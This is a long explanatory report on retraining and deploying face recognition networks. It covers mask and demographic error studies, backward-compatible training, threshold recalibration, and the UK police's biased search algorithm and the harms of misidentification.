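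Face networks may learn similar shortcuts, since many people keep the same glasses and hairstyle for years. A network that learns to ignore glasses might rely more on hair, and would do worse when somebody gets a haircut. This is a guess, because the experiments used networks that sort images into a few fixed classes, while a face network must distinguish between people it has never seen. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, warns more generally that removing known shortcuts can push a model towards unknown ones. Engineers therefore can't list in advance everything a repair might damage.

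Engineers need to run the failure search again on the retrained network, starting both inside the old failure regions and at new random points. They should give the old and retrained networks the same number of attempts and repeat the search with several random seeds. Otherwise, a search that gets stuck could look like a successful repair.

The search should also record how far each change moves the similarity score, even if the answer stays right. When Alavi changed one of eight shortcuts, the other seven often outweighed it and the answer stayed the same. A check that counted only changed answers found nothing in three of five training runs, while one that measured changes in the network's scores found all eight shortcuts. For a face network, a haircut that lowers a score from 0.80 to 0.55 is worth investigating even if the pair still passes, because the effects of several changes can add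 up.

Once engineers retrain the model again on the new failures, those cases are no longer held out, so the next version needs a final test on different people.

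## Masks and demographic gaps in commercial systems

Vendors rarely publish how they repair their networks, so most of the evidence on commercial repairs comes from outsiders who test the products before and after. They have documented two failures this way. In 2020, face masks made commercial algorithms reject far more people, and within months some developers submitted versions that did much better. Testers have also shown since 2018 that commercial systems make more errors on some demographic groups than on others, and progress on that problem has been slower and less even.

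### Masked faces before and after the pandemic began

Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, tested 89 algorithms on 6.2 million government photos to see how well they handled masked faces. Developers had sent the algorithms to NIST before mid-March 2020, without expecting such a test. The stored images were portraits from immigration offices, and the new ones were webcam photos of travellers entering the United States. Software located the landmarks on each traveller's face and drew a plain mask over it. Each algorithm then compared the masked photo with an unmasked portrait, much as a border gate would.

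At a false match rate of one in 100,000, the best algorithms rejected about 0.3% of same-person pairs without masks and about 5% with the largest mask, which hid around 70% of the face. Some other algorithms rejected fewer than 1% of the unmasked pairs but between 20% and 50% of the masked ones. These rates include photos that the software could not process, often because it found no face, so fixing some of the failures would require a better face detector.

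NIST used digital masks so that it could compare the same photos with and without a mask, and vary the mask's shape, colour and height. Wide masks caused about twice as many rejections as round ones. Most algorithms did worse with black masks than with light blue ones, and NIST did not find out why. But digital masks fit every face, have no pattern and can't affect a camera's exposure, as a real black mask might.

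In November, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) added 65 newer algorithms. Some developers had cut their error rates on masked faces by as much as tenfold. The table compares the two studies.

| Measure | Algorithms from before mid-March 2020 | Later algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Best rejection rates, no mask | about 0.3% | 0.3–0.5% |
| Best rejection rates, masked | about 5% | 2.4–5% |
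| Rejection rates of some algorithms that did well without masks | 20–50% | 10–40% |
| Median increase, mask below the nose | 10-fold | 6-fold |
| Median increase, mask at a typical height | 25-fold | 20-fold |
| Median increase, mask near the eyes | 36-fold | 30-fold |

The tenfold improvements came from developers who were catching up. Since the best error rate on masked faces was 2.4%, a developer whose rate fell tenfold probably started at 24% or worse. The leaders improved much less. With the largest mask, the best rate was still about 5%, and a few of the older algorithms remained among the most accurate. NIST reports that the median algorithm improved by around 25%, but that figure compares two different groups of developers, some of whom may have done nothing about masks.

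NIST tests each algorithm as sealed software, and it did not know which ones developers had designed for masks. Retraining on masked faces is a likely explanation for the biggest gains, because a developer can draw masks on labelled photos it already has. Ordinary progress would be too slow to explain these gains, since the Federation of American Scientists reports that error rates in NIST's tests have roughly halved every two years. But developers could also have changed the design of their algorithms. Ngan and colleagues describe a system that detects a mask and then compares only the area around the eyes.

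Some of the gains may also be specific to NIST's digital masks. The July report documented how the software drew them, so developers could have trained on identical ones. The November study would then have tested those developers' algorithms on new people, but with the same kind of masks they had trained on. In NIST's *Face Recognition Software Shows Improvement in Recognizing Masked Faces*, Ngan advises operators to test their own algorithm on people wearing real masks.

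### What happened to unmasked faces and false matches

The leading algorithms improved on masked faces without a visible loss of accuracy on unmasked ones. The best still rejected about 0.3% of unmasked pairs in November. NIST ran every new algorithm on both kinds of photo, so a developer could not hide a loss on unmasked faces by submitting a version that worked only on masks. Some developers' algorithms may still have lost accuracy on unmasked faces, since the 0.3% figure covers only the best ones.

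When only the new photo was masked, most algorithms falsely matched slightly fewer strangers than they did without masks. When both photos were masked, most falsely matched 10 to 100 times as many at the same threshold, so an algorithm set to accept one stranger in 100,000 would accept between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. These networks probably score two masked faces as more similar partly because both contain a mask.

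Many algorithms also rejected fewer same-person pairs when both photos were masked, so a developer who measured only false rejections would have missed the problem. The risk is greatest for a device such as a phone whose owner enrolled while wearing a mask, because a masked stranger would have a better chance of unlocking it.

Algorithms from Idemia and Pensees kept nearly the same false match rate for every combination of masked and unmasked photos, so the problem was avoidable. But in 2026, masks still increased rejections in all six systems that Ramesh and colleagues tested with CounterFace.

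### Gender Shades and its re-audit

Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, drew wide attention to demographic errors in commercial face software. It tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii (the maker of Face++) on gender classification, which means labelling a face as male or female and is a different task from recognising a person. Microsoft's product misclassified 20.8% of darker-skinned women, according to *Microsoft Improves Biased Facial Recognition Technology* (Corbett and Vanian, 2018). Silicon Republic reported that 93.6% of the faces Microsoft's product misclassified were darker-skinned.

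Their photos, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, can't be used to test recognition, according to *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021), because a recognition test needs at least two photos of each person. Their study therefore did not directly measure false matches or false non-matches.

In June 2018, Microsoft announced that it had cut error rates by a factor of up to 20 for darker-skinned men and women, and by a factor of nine for all women. It had expanded and revised its training and benchmark data, started collecting more images with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. The Federation of American Scientists credits the improvement to balancing the datasets, but Microsoft made all three changes together and published no separate result for each. Because the benchmark data changed, it is also unclear whether the company tested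 the old and new versions on the same images.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019) provide a more independent check in *Actionable Auditing*. They reran the original benchmark in August 2018 and found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7% to 30.4%. These must be percentage points, since a relative cut of 30% would have left Microsoft's rate above 14%, far from the improvement the company announced. Microsoft's rate therefore fell from 20.8% to 3.1% or less.

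Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, and found error rates for darker-skinned women of 31.37% and 22.50%, respectively. This fits the idea that public criticism pushed the three named companies to act, but it doesn't prove it. Without earlier results on these photos, we can't rule out that Amazon and Kairos also improved from a worse start.

Using the same photos made the results comparable, but the companies already knew which groups and which task the auditors had examined, so they could have concentrated on those. In *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru and colleagues warn that vendors may fix only what an audit covers. Neither audit could show whether the companies' recognition products had improved for the same women.

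### NIST's demographic results

NIST published its first large report on demographic effects in face recognition in December 2019 and has tested hundreds of algorithms since. NIST compares high-quality portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, and counts how often an algorithm accepts them as the same person. Region of birth is a rough proxy for race. Each algorithm uses a single match threshold for everyone.

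The Federation of American Scientists analysed NIST's results from March 2025. The table shows how many times higher the false match rate was for the first group than for the second, averaged over the ten best algorithms.

| Groups compared | Ratio of false match rates |
|---|---|
| Born in West Africa, born in Eastern Europe | about 23 |
| Women, men | about 4.6 |
| Over 65, aged 20 to 35 | about 2.9 |

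The differences grow when several of these traits coincide. The most accurate algorithm falsely matched about one in 15,000 pairs of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, but about one in 50 pairs of West African women over 65. Before rounding, the second rate was 358 times the first.

Even the lower rate is about twice the 0.00003 that NIST aimed for when it set the thresholds, possibly because people of the same sex, age and region tend to look more alike than random strangers. The thresholds may also come from a different kind of photo, since a NIST annex describes a demographic test whose threshold came from mugshots.

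Searching a gallery magnifies these differences. Suppose a gallery holds 100 people from the same group as the person in the new photo. If comparisons were independent, a false match rate of one in 15,000 would produce a false alarm in about 0.7% of searches, while a rate of one in 50 would do so in about 87%. A real system would use a stricter threshold for a search, and some search algorithms don't simply compare the new face with each template. But the group with more false matches per comparison would normally still have more false alarms.

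The largest ratios are the least certain. There are fewer photos of a group as narrow as West African women over 65, and dividing one uncertain rate by another adds to the uncertainty. Cameras, lighting and the number of photos filed under the wrong name may also differ between countries. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the Federation that his company sees differences between racial groups of about 1.5-fold in practice. He has a commercial interest in a low figure, and the Federation gives no data to support his estimate.

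*Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (November 2026) found smaller gaps in other photos. One system's false match rate was 8.7 times as high for Indian faces as for White faces, and its rate for Black faces equalled the median of the groups. For seven openly available systems, the highest group's rate was 2.8 to 3.6 times the lowest. On the first system, the rate for women was 2.5 times the rate for men. The gap between the sexes also appeared in NIST's study, but the order of the ethnic groups differed.

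The 8.7 figure also depended heavily on how the researchers removed suspected duplicate identities. A different cutoff raised it to 15.7, so labels and data cleaning may explain some of the disagreement between studies.

Demographic differences in false non-matches are much smaller than those in false matches in NIST's tests. NIST attributes them largely to photography. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and a camera at a fixed height photographs tall people from below and short people from above. Better lighting or a movable camera may fix these errors more cheaply than new training images.

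### Whether the gaps are closing

The Federation also tracked the false match ratios of eight companies that had each submitted at least four versions of their algorithm. The gaps by region, sex and age all tended to shrink over time for Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing. SenseTime's gaps grew, and the other companies had mixed results. Overall accuracy improved in the same period, so a company can reduce errors for every group and still widen the relative gaps between them.

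These results show that large gaps are not inevitable, but they don't show what the successful companies changed. Klare told the Federation that NIST's results had helped his company find differences between racial groups and take steps to reduce them. His statement comes close to describing the repair cycle at a company, but he did not say whether the steps included new training data.

In 2022 Idemia reported near-identical false match rates across demographic groups and the fairest results among the 100 most accurate algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it was in the top tier for fairness of false positives in NIST's identification test. Both claims are the company's own, though the 2022 claim fits the downward trend that the Federation found.

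The field as a whole has not closed the gap. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that demographic disparities persisted in the September 2026 update. Vendors may now have more reason to work on them. *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reports that the leading algorithms perform so similarly on NIST's older tests that competition is moving to demographics and difficult photos.

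Which algorithm is fairest depends on the measure of fairness. In this invented example, two algorithms have the following numbers of false matches per 100,000 pairs in five equal-sized groups.

| Algorithm | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 | Highest divided by lowest | Highest divided by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 6 | 3 |

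Algorithm B looks fairer by the first measure and algorithm A by the second, because A has one group with unusually few errors and B has one with unusually many. NIST publishes both kinds of measure and several others. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) reports that research by the testing company Fime and academic partners found no single measure reliable. A vendor that retrains to improve one published ratio may barely help the people with the most errors.

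### Whether balanced training data equalises errors

If a network's training data includes few people from a group, training does little to teach it the features that distinguish them. This would lead to more false matches within the group, which is the kind of gap that NIST finds. In a 2011 study that supports this explanation, Western algorithms did better on Caucasian faces than on East Asian ones, while algorithms from East Asia did the reverse. The Federation of American Scientists considers training data the likely reason, although the developers may have differed in other ways.

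Adding people to the training data until every group is the same size has given mixed results in experiments. According to the Federation, some networks trained on balanced data still had unequal error rates, and some less balanced sets produced smaller gaps and better accuracy.

Balancing the number of images per group doesn't make the images comparable. The training set BUPT-Balancedface has the same number of images of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces, but researchers later found that the Asian and Indian faces were consistently larger in the pictures. Training a network on this set would expose it to different image conditions for different groups.

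Another is that people within a group vary. Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories*, used software that scores how strongly each image resembles each of four ethnic groups. In the simplest version of their method, the score for group $y$ is

$$E_y = \frac{1}{N_y}\sum_{j=1}^{N_y}\left(\frac{1}{M_j}\sum_{i=1}^{M_j} e_{ji}\right)$$

where $N_y$ is the number of people labelled as members of the group, $M_j$ is the number of images of person $j$, and $e_{ji}$ is the score of image $i$ of that person for the group. The method finds the group with the lowest $E_y$, removes the person in it with the lowest average score, and repeats.

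Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, with average scores of 0.9 and 0.7. They are balanced by the usual count, but this method would remove people from the second group until its average rose, even though the groups would then be unequal in size.

Neto and colleagues trained more than 65 networks after removing between 3.5% and 50% of the people in the training data. They report smaller gaps than when they removed the same number of people at random, and accuracy that sometimes matched or exceeded that of networks trained on the full set. So carefully choosing whom to remove can matter more than equalising the counts.

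The first people their method removes are those who don't closely resemble any one group, which would include many people of mixed ancestry. A network trained without them might recognise such people less well, and a test that sorts everyone into four groups would not show it.

Synthetic faces can make a training set much more even. Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026), in *SynthFaces*, generated 500,000 images of 10,000 artificial people, with ages, races and genders chosen in equal shares. They trained a recognition network on the images and compared it with networks trained on two other synthetic sets. At a false match rate of 0.1%, they divided each racial group's false non-match rate by the rate for everyone:

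$$\mathrm{SER}_g = \frac{\mathrm{FNMR}_g}{\mathrm{FNMR}_{\text{all}}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the group has the average error rate. For the worst-off group, the ratio averaged 1.10 over five benchmarks, compared with 1.53 and 1.28 for the other networks. Karpukhin and colleagues describe the drop from 1.53 as a 40% reduction, but it is 28%.

The balanced network was also less accurate overall, which can improve its score on this measure. Suppose one network rejects 1% of all same-person pairs and 2% of those in the worst-off group, for a ratio of 2. Another rejects 10% of all pairs and 11% of those in the worst-off group, for a ratio of 1.1. The second network has a lower ratio but is worse for everyone, and the gap is one percentage point in both.

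The comparison has other weaknesses. The balanced network was larger and trained on about 200,000 more images than the one with the ratio of 1.53, so balance may not explain the whole difference. Karpukhin and colleagues also compared only false non-matches by group, so their experiment doesn't show how balance affects false matches, where NIST found much larger differences.

### Causes outside the training set

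A gap can also come from how people appear in photos. Women's hair may cover more of the face, and beard styles differ between countries. The people in the gallery matter too. The American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's Rekognition and found that it matched 28 members of the US Congress to mugshots of other people, and that people of colour were over-represented among the errors. Amazon replied that the test had used a confidence threshold of 80%, when the company recommended 99% for police work, and that the mix of people in the mugshot gallery could have produced the bias. New training data would not correct a badly chosen threshold or an uneven gallery.

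Difficult images may widen the demographic gaps. In *UFPR-PEs*, Diano, Biesseck and colleagues (2026) examined this with public videos of 5,103 Brazilian politicians. They used an ArcFace network to compare 547,519 video frames with a gallery of 70,861 official portraits. The race labels are those the politicians declared in their election records. The table shows how often the correct person ranked first.

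| Difficulty | Similarity between frame and own portrait | Frames | Right person first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.60 or more | 240,085 | 99.97% |
| Medium | between 0.30 and 0.60 | 280,008 | 98.97% |
| Hard | 0.30 or less | 27,426 | 19.10% |

All racial groups had nearly perfect results on the easy and medium frames. On the hard ones, the network recognised white politicians most often, black and *parda* politicians somewhat less, and yellow and indigenous politicians least. (*Parda* is a Brazilian census category with no direct equivalent in the United States; *yellow* is the census term for people of East Asian descent.)

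Diano and colleagues sensibly conclude that testers must consider demographic gaps together with image difficulty, but they defined difficulty by the similarity score. A frame that scores at least 0.60 against its own portrait will nearly always score lower against the others, so this definition almost guarantees high accuracy on the easy frames. If the network handled one group badly, more of that group's frames would fall in the hard set, and comparing accuracy within each set would hide part of the gap. Sorting frames by a measure independent of the network, such as blur or head angle, would give a clearer answer.

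The groups' accuracy ranking also changed with the task. When some of the people searched for were missing from the gallery, the indigenous group had the highest accuracy, although it had been among the lowest when everybody was present. Few Brazilians are indigenous, so both results may depend on a small number of politicians. The November 2026 study offers some separate evidence on image quality. Its seven open systems had slightly larger false match ratios on images of security-camera quality (3.2 to 3.9) than on ordinary photos (2.8 to 3.6).

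Demographic groups are hard to define. A training set with many Black Americans may still include few people who look like East Africans, and researchers disagree about whether to sort people by ancestry, skin tone or their own description. Diano and colleagues note that electoral quotas and public funding may influence which category a Brazilian politician declares. A developer who collects images to fill a gap has to choose one definition, and the result may differ under another.

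Training data very probably explains part of the gap in false matches. Some vendors have narrowed their gaps, and the 2011 study found that algorithms did better on faces from their developers' own region. But no public experiment on a commercial recognition system has changed only the training data and measured false matches by group before and after, so it is unknown how much of the gap targeted training could remove. When the gap is in false non-matches, developers have more reason to check the camera and lighting first.

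### Harms from misidentification

As of March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States that involved a mistaken face recognition match. Most of the people arrested were Black. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit. Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, spent 11 hours in detention over a carjacking, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. The true number of such arrests may be higher, because a case is counted only if somebody learns that police used face recognition.

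Police decisions contributed to many of these arrests. Officers steered the victim towards identifying Gatlin. After a system matched Robert Williams to a shadowed image from a shop camera, officers failed to check his alibi. Police in New York arrested Trevis Williams even though he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect the victim had first described. A network with equal error rates would have reduced the chance of a wrong match, but it would not have made the officers check other evidence.

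False matches at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had the same mixture of causes. From 2012 to 2020 its stores used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, mainly in neighbourhoods where most people were not white. Acting on false matches, staff confronted customers, ordered some to leave and searched an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators found more false matches in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities. They also found that the system contained poor-quality photos and that staff had not learned how to interpret an alert. They banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

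Human reviewers don't reliably catch these false matches. People often misjudge the same pairs of faces that software does, and they are generally better at recognising faces of their own race.

### Why masks were the easier case

Developers could make masked training images by drawing masks on labelled photos they already had. Reducing false matches among older West African women requires labelled photos of many different women in that group, because the network has to learn to tell them apart. Drawing on photos of other people can't supply these, and generated faces may lack variety if the photos used to train the generator did.

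Masks were also easier to test. NIST could compare the same pair of photos with and without a mask, so it knew that the mask had caused any change in the result. To measure the effect of ethnicity, researchers have to compare different people, whose photos may also differ in lighting, camera and labeling errors. Software can edit apparent ethnicity, but the edit would probably also change the features that identify the person.

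The two problems also differ in what counts as success. For masks, a developer needed to lower one rejection rate without raising false matches, and every customer with masked users wanted that. For demographic gaps, a developer has to consider many groups and several measures that can conflict, and improving results for one group may widen the gap with another. Masks were the easier problem, but in November 2020 the best algorithms still rejected about eight times as many masked faces as unmasked ones, and most developers had not yet dealt with false matches between two masked people.

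## Putting a retrained model into service

A retrained network that passes its tests can still cause failures when it replaces the old one. Its embeddings usually can't be compared with the stored templates, and its scores need a new threshold. Even if it makes fewer errors on average, it may reject some people the old network recognised. Most organisations that use face recognition buy it from a vendor, so they can't retrain the network themselves and have to manage its failures in other ways.

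### Why old templates stop working

Training controls the angles between embeddings, but not the direction in which any one person's embeddings point. In an invented example where embeddings have only two numbers, each one is a direction on a flat page. The old network places Ana's photos at 10 degrees and Ben's at 80, while the new one places Ana's at 100 degrees and Ben's at 170. Both networks keep the two people 70 degrees apart, so each works well on its own. But when the new network embeds a photo of Ana, the result is 90 degrees from her old template, a score of 0, and 20 degrees from Ben's old template, a score of 0.94.

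In *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning* (2020), Shen, Xiong and colleagues trained an old network on half of the 59,000 people in a collection of celebrity photos and independently trained a new one on all of them. When the new network processed one side of each comparison and the old network processed the other, the system accepted almost none of the same-person comparisons in the IJB-C benchmark.

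The simplest remedy is backfilling, which means running every enrolled photo through the new network and replacing all the templates. This takes a lot of computing for a gallery of millions, and it is impossible if the operator deleted the photos after enrolment. The operator would then have to enrol people again, which is possible for office staff but not for people on a shop's watch list.

A lightly fine-tuned network starts from the old weights, so its embeddings may stay close enough to the old network's for the old templates to work. Engineers should test this on pairs of photos, processing one photo in each pair with the old network and the other with the new one.

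### Training a network to work with old templates

Shen and colleagues developed backward-compatible training, which adds a second term to the usual loss. It uses the centres in the old network's classification layer:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L(C_{\text{new}}, w) + \lambda\, L(C_{\text{old}}, w)$$

Here $w$ is the new network's weights, $C_{\text{new}}$ is the new centres and $C_{\text{old}}$ is the old ones, which stay frozen. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the added term, called the influence loss. This loss is low when the new network places each photo near the old centre for the person in it, where the old network also placed that person's photos. For each person added to the training data later, the researchers made a substitute centre by averaging the old network's embeddings of that person's photos.

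The table shows the results on IJB-C, in percent. Verification is the share of same-person comparisons accepted at a false match rate of 0.01%. Search is the share of enrolled people found when 1% of searches for people outside the gallery raise a false alarm.

| New photos processed by | Templates made by | Verification | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old network | Old network | 77.86 | 59.34 |
| New network, ordinary training | Old network | 0.0 | 0.0 |
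| New network, trained to copy the old embeddings | Old network | 3.10 | 0.50 |
| New network, compatible training | Old network | 80.59 | 70.70 |
| New network, compatible training | Same new network | 85.58 | 74.40 |
| New network, ordinary training | Same new network | 86.96 | 76.88 |

With compatible training, the operator gets part of the benefit without reprocessing any photos. For verification, the share of the possible gain is

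$$\frac{80.59-77.86}{86.96-77.86} = 30\%$$

and for search it is 65%. The rest of the gain requires new templates.

Shen and colleagues' results show a loss of accuracy, although their abstract says the method doesn't sacrifice it. Even after full reprocessing, the compatible network rejected 14.4% of same-person comparisons, compared with 13.0% for the ordinary one. *Metric Compatible Training for Online Backfilling in Large-Scale Retrieval* (2023) also describes such networks as clearly worse at telling classes apart.

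Compatible training failed in two of the researchers' tests. One made a large change to the loss function, from an ordinary classifier to one with a margin, and the other made every number in the new embedding zero or positive. Compatible training did work across several versions. A third network, trained only for compatibility with the second, scored 53.98% on the first network's templates. That was higher than the first network's own 41.45% but lower than the second's 56.34%, so some of the benefit was lost.

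Later methods try to reduce this drawback. *Towards Universal Backward-Compatible Representation Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2022) cleans up the old network's noisy embeddings before training the new network to fit them. Other methods use a small added network to convert old templates into the new form. *FastFill* (2023) combines such a conversion with a rule for choosing which templates to reprocess first. Before any reprocessing, it did about 10% better on a collection of general photos than the original compatible training. Conversion is especially useful to an operator that has deleted its photos.

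An operator that still has the photos can put a compatible network into service immediately and replace the templates in the background. Until all the templates are replaced, the gallery holds two kinds. Their scores may differ, so each kind may need its own threshold.

### Setting the threshold again

Even with every template replaced, the old threshold will usually be wrong. In this invented example, scores follow a normal distribution. Different-person pairs have an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.10 with the old network, and 0.02 and 0.11 with the new one. If $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than $z$ standard deviations above its average, the false match rate at threshold $\tau$ is

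$$\mathrm{FMR}(\tau) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

The old threshold of 0.37 is 3.7 standard deviations above the average similarity score for pairs of different people with the old network, but only 3.18 above it with the new one. Pairs of the same person score 0.60 on average with the old network and 0.68 with the new one, and the standard deviation is 0.13 for both.

| Network | Threshold | False matches per 100,000 pairs | Same-person pairs rejected |
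|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.370 | 11 | 3.8% |
| New | 0.370 | 73 | 0.9% |
| New | 0.427 | 11 | 2.6% |

If the operator kept the old threshold, rejections would fall by three quarters and the retraining would look very successful, but the system would accept nearly seven times as many strangers. With the threshold corrected to keep the false match rate the same, the new network rejects about a third fewer people than the old one. Real scores rarely follow a normal distribution at the extremes, so engineers need to count false matches on real pairs of people who weren't in the training data.

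### People the new network newly rejects

A retrained network can make fewer errors overall and still reject people the old one accepted. Suppose 10,000 employees each use the gate once in the morning. In the example above, the old network would reject about 384 of them and the new one about 258, or 126 fewer. The new network may have fixed 126 failures and caused none, or fixed 226 and caused 100. In the second case, 100 employees who got in the day before would be rejected.

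Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call such reversals negative flips. They developed a training method, focal distillation, that keeps the new network close to the old one mainly on images that the old one got right. In outline, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\sum_i \big(\alpha + \beta\, r_i\big)\,D_i$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss and $D_i$ measures how much the two networks' outputs differ on image $i$. The value of $r_i$ is 1 if the old network classified the image correctly and 0 if it didn't. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=5$, for example, a difference on a correctly classified image counts six times as much as one on a misclassified image. Copying the old network equally on all images would also preserve its mistakes, including the ones that engineers were trying to repair.

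Yan and colleagues found that using several old networks together as the reference reduced negative flips further without lowering accuracy. They tested this on image classification, so the benefit for face recognition is uncertain. Backward-compatible training doesn't solve the problem by itself, because Shen and colleagues count a network as compatible if its overall accuracy rises, even if it gets worse at recognizing some people.

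Before switching to the new network, an operator can run both networks for a week while only the old one controls the gate. This identifies many of the people whom only the new network would reject, and they can then provide better enrolment photos.

### What buyers can do

Retraining requires the network's weights and suitable training data. Compatible training also requires the old classification layer, which only the developer is likely to have. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the companies behind the best systems reveal little about how they work or what data they use. UK police forces mainly buy their software from NEC, Cognitec and Idemia, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office.

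A buyer can report failures to the vendor, change the threshold, restrict how it uses the system, install a newer version or switch suppliers. Essex Police, for example, paused live face recognition after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (*Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use*, 2026).

A newer version is often the easiest option, but it only helps if the buyer installs it. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that police were still using version 5.5, from 2020, when Cognitec had reached version 5.9.

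### The UK police algorithm

Police across the UK use that Cognitec software to search about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory tested it in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the government published in December 2025. The testers photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them in a gallery of about 180,000 images. They ran 3,513 searches for people in the gallery and 3,914 for people outside it. The table shows the percentage of searches that found the right person when that person was in the gallery, and the percentage that raised a false alarm when the person was not.

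| Threshold | Right person found | False alarms, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 2.7 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 13.1 | 2.4 | 18.6 | 23.7 | 38.5 |
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 32.6 | 11.6 | 43.7 | 51.0 | 71.6 |

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false alarms, but the system then missed matches more often for some racial groups than for others. It found 97.9% of Asian people, 91.3% of white people and 86.9% of Black people.

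News reports said that false alarms were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women at some settings. That ratio comes from the 0.80 threshold, where the rate for white women was 0.1% with a standard error just as large. This suggests that a single white woman accounted for all the false alarms in her group, so the ratio is very uncertain. The gap is not in doubt, because at the 0.75 threshold the rates were 38.5% for Black women and 3.2% for white women.

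Police chiefs had learned of the bias more than a year earlier. Drawing on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the council raised the threshold after a warning in September 2024, which reduced the bias significantly. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained of losing leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

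The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many useful leads police lost, because some of the missing matches must have been wrong. But the laboratory's results probably understate the loss. Its photos were mostly sharp and well framed. Police often search with stills from security cameras, and even correct matches tend to score lower with those images.

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test describes reissued training and guidance, a replacement algorithm and a request for an inspection, but doesn't mention the threshold increase or its reversal. The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using. The summary states that the operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the gallery. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower.

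The real gallery is also about 106 times as large as the test gallery. If comparisons were independent, a false alarm rate of 2.7% would grow to

$$1-(1-0.027)^{106} \approx 95\%$$

That is only a rough guide, and the police gallery has a different demographic mix. But it suggests that at such a threshold, many searches for people outside the gallery would return a possible match. Police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a vendor's article on an official inspection. The figures don't show how many of those matches were correct.

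The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a separate laboratory test reports that the replacement algorithm, from Idemia, can search accurately at settings with no significant demographic variation. The Home Office planned to choose those settings from the test results and other evidence, then monitor the system in use. Choosing new settings is sensible because the Cognitec threshold can't be carried over. Police still have the photos they need to make new templates.

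The Home Office expected the new algorithm to be in use in 2026. In November, however, police inspectors reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises Guardian coverage. This suggests that the old algorithm was still in use when they inspected the forces. The inspectors also found that police had kept custody photos they should have deleted. Reprocessing the gallery for the new algorithm would be a good time to remove them.

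That month, in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the government announced plans for a law on police use of the technology and for an independent oversight body with powers to enforce standards.

### Rejecting poor images and trying again

It is best to refuse an image that nobody could identify. The inspectors found that police had uploaded blurred images and images with several faces, which made reliable matches less likely. Software could stop many of these before a search. Some other images need only a small correction. The National Physical Laboratory's testers checked 28 photos that gave odd results, in some cases because the software hadn't found the eyes or had matched a small face in the background. They could mark the eyes by hand and repeat the search.

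A bad stored photo also weakens every later search for that person. FutureScot's *Poor quality custody images risks facial recognition technology in Scotland* reports that a watchdog raised this problem about Scottish police custody photos.

At a gate, the system can ask for another photo. With the new network and corrected threshold in the example above, 2.6% of employees fail on the first try. If the second try were independent of the first, only 0.07% would fail both. But someone who keeps their sunglasses on will probably fail again, so the gate should tell people what to change. Each retry also gives a stranger another chance to get in, and two independent tries would raise false matches from 11 to about 22 per 100,000. So the operator needs to limit the number of tries and account for retries when setting the threshold.

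### How much human review can correct

The Home Office relies on human review to protect people from the bias in the police algorithm. A trained operator compares the returned photos with the image from the crime, then an investigating officer checks the match and looks for other evidence. The National Physical Laboratory left this review out of its test, so its results don't measure how many false matches the reviewers catch.

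If reviewers missed false matches as often as individual human judges did on CPLFW, the benchmark with large differences in pose, one reviewer would let through about 19 of every 100 false matches. Two would let through about four if their mistakes were independent, but people who look alike will often fool both. A search of 19 million photos also picks out the strangers who look most like the suspect, so these comparisons may be harder than those in the benchmark.

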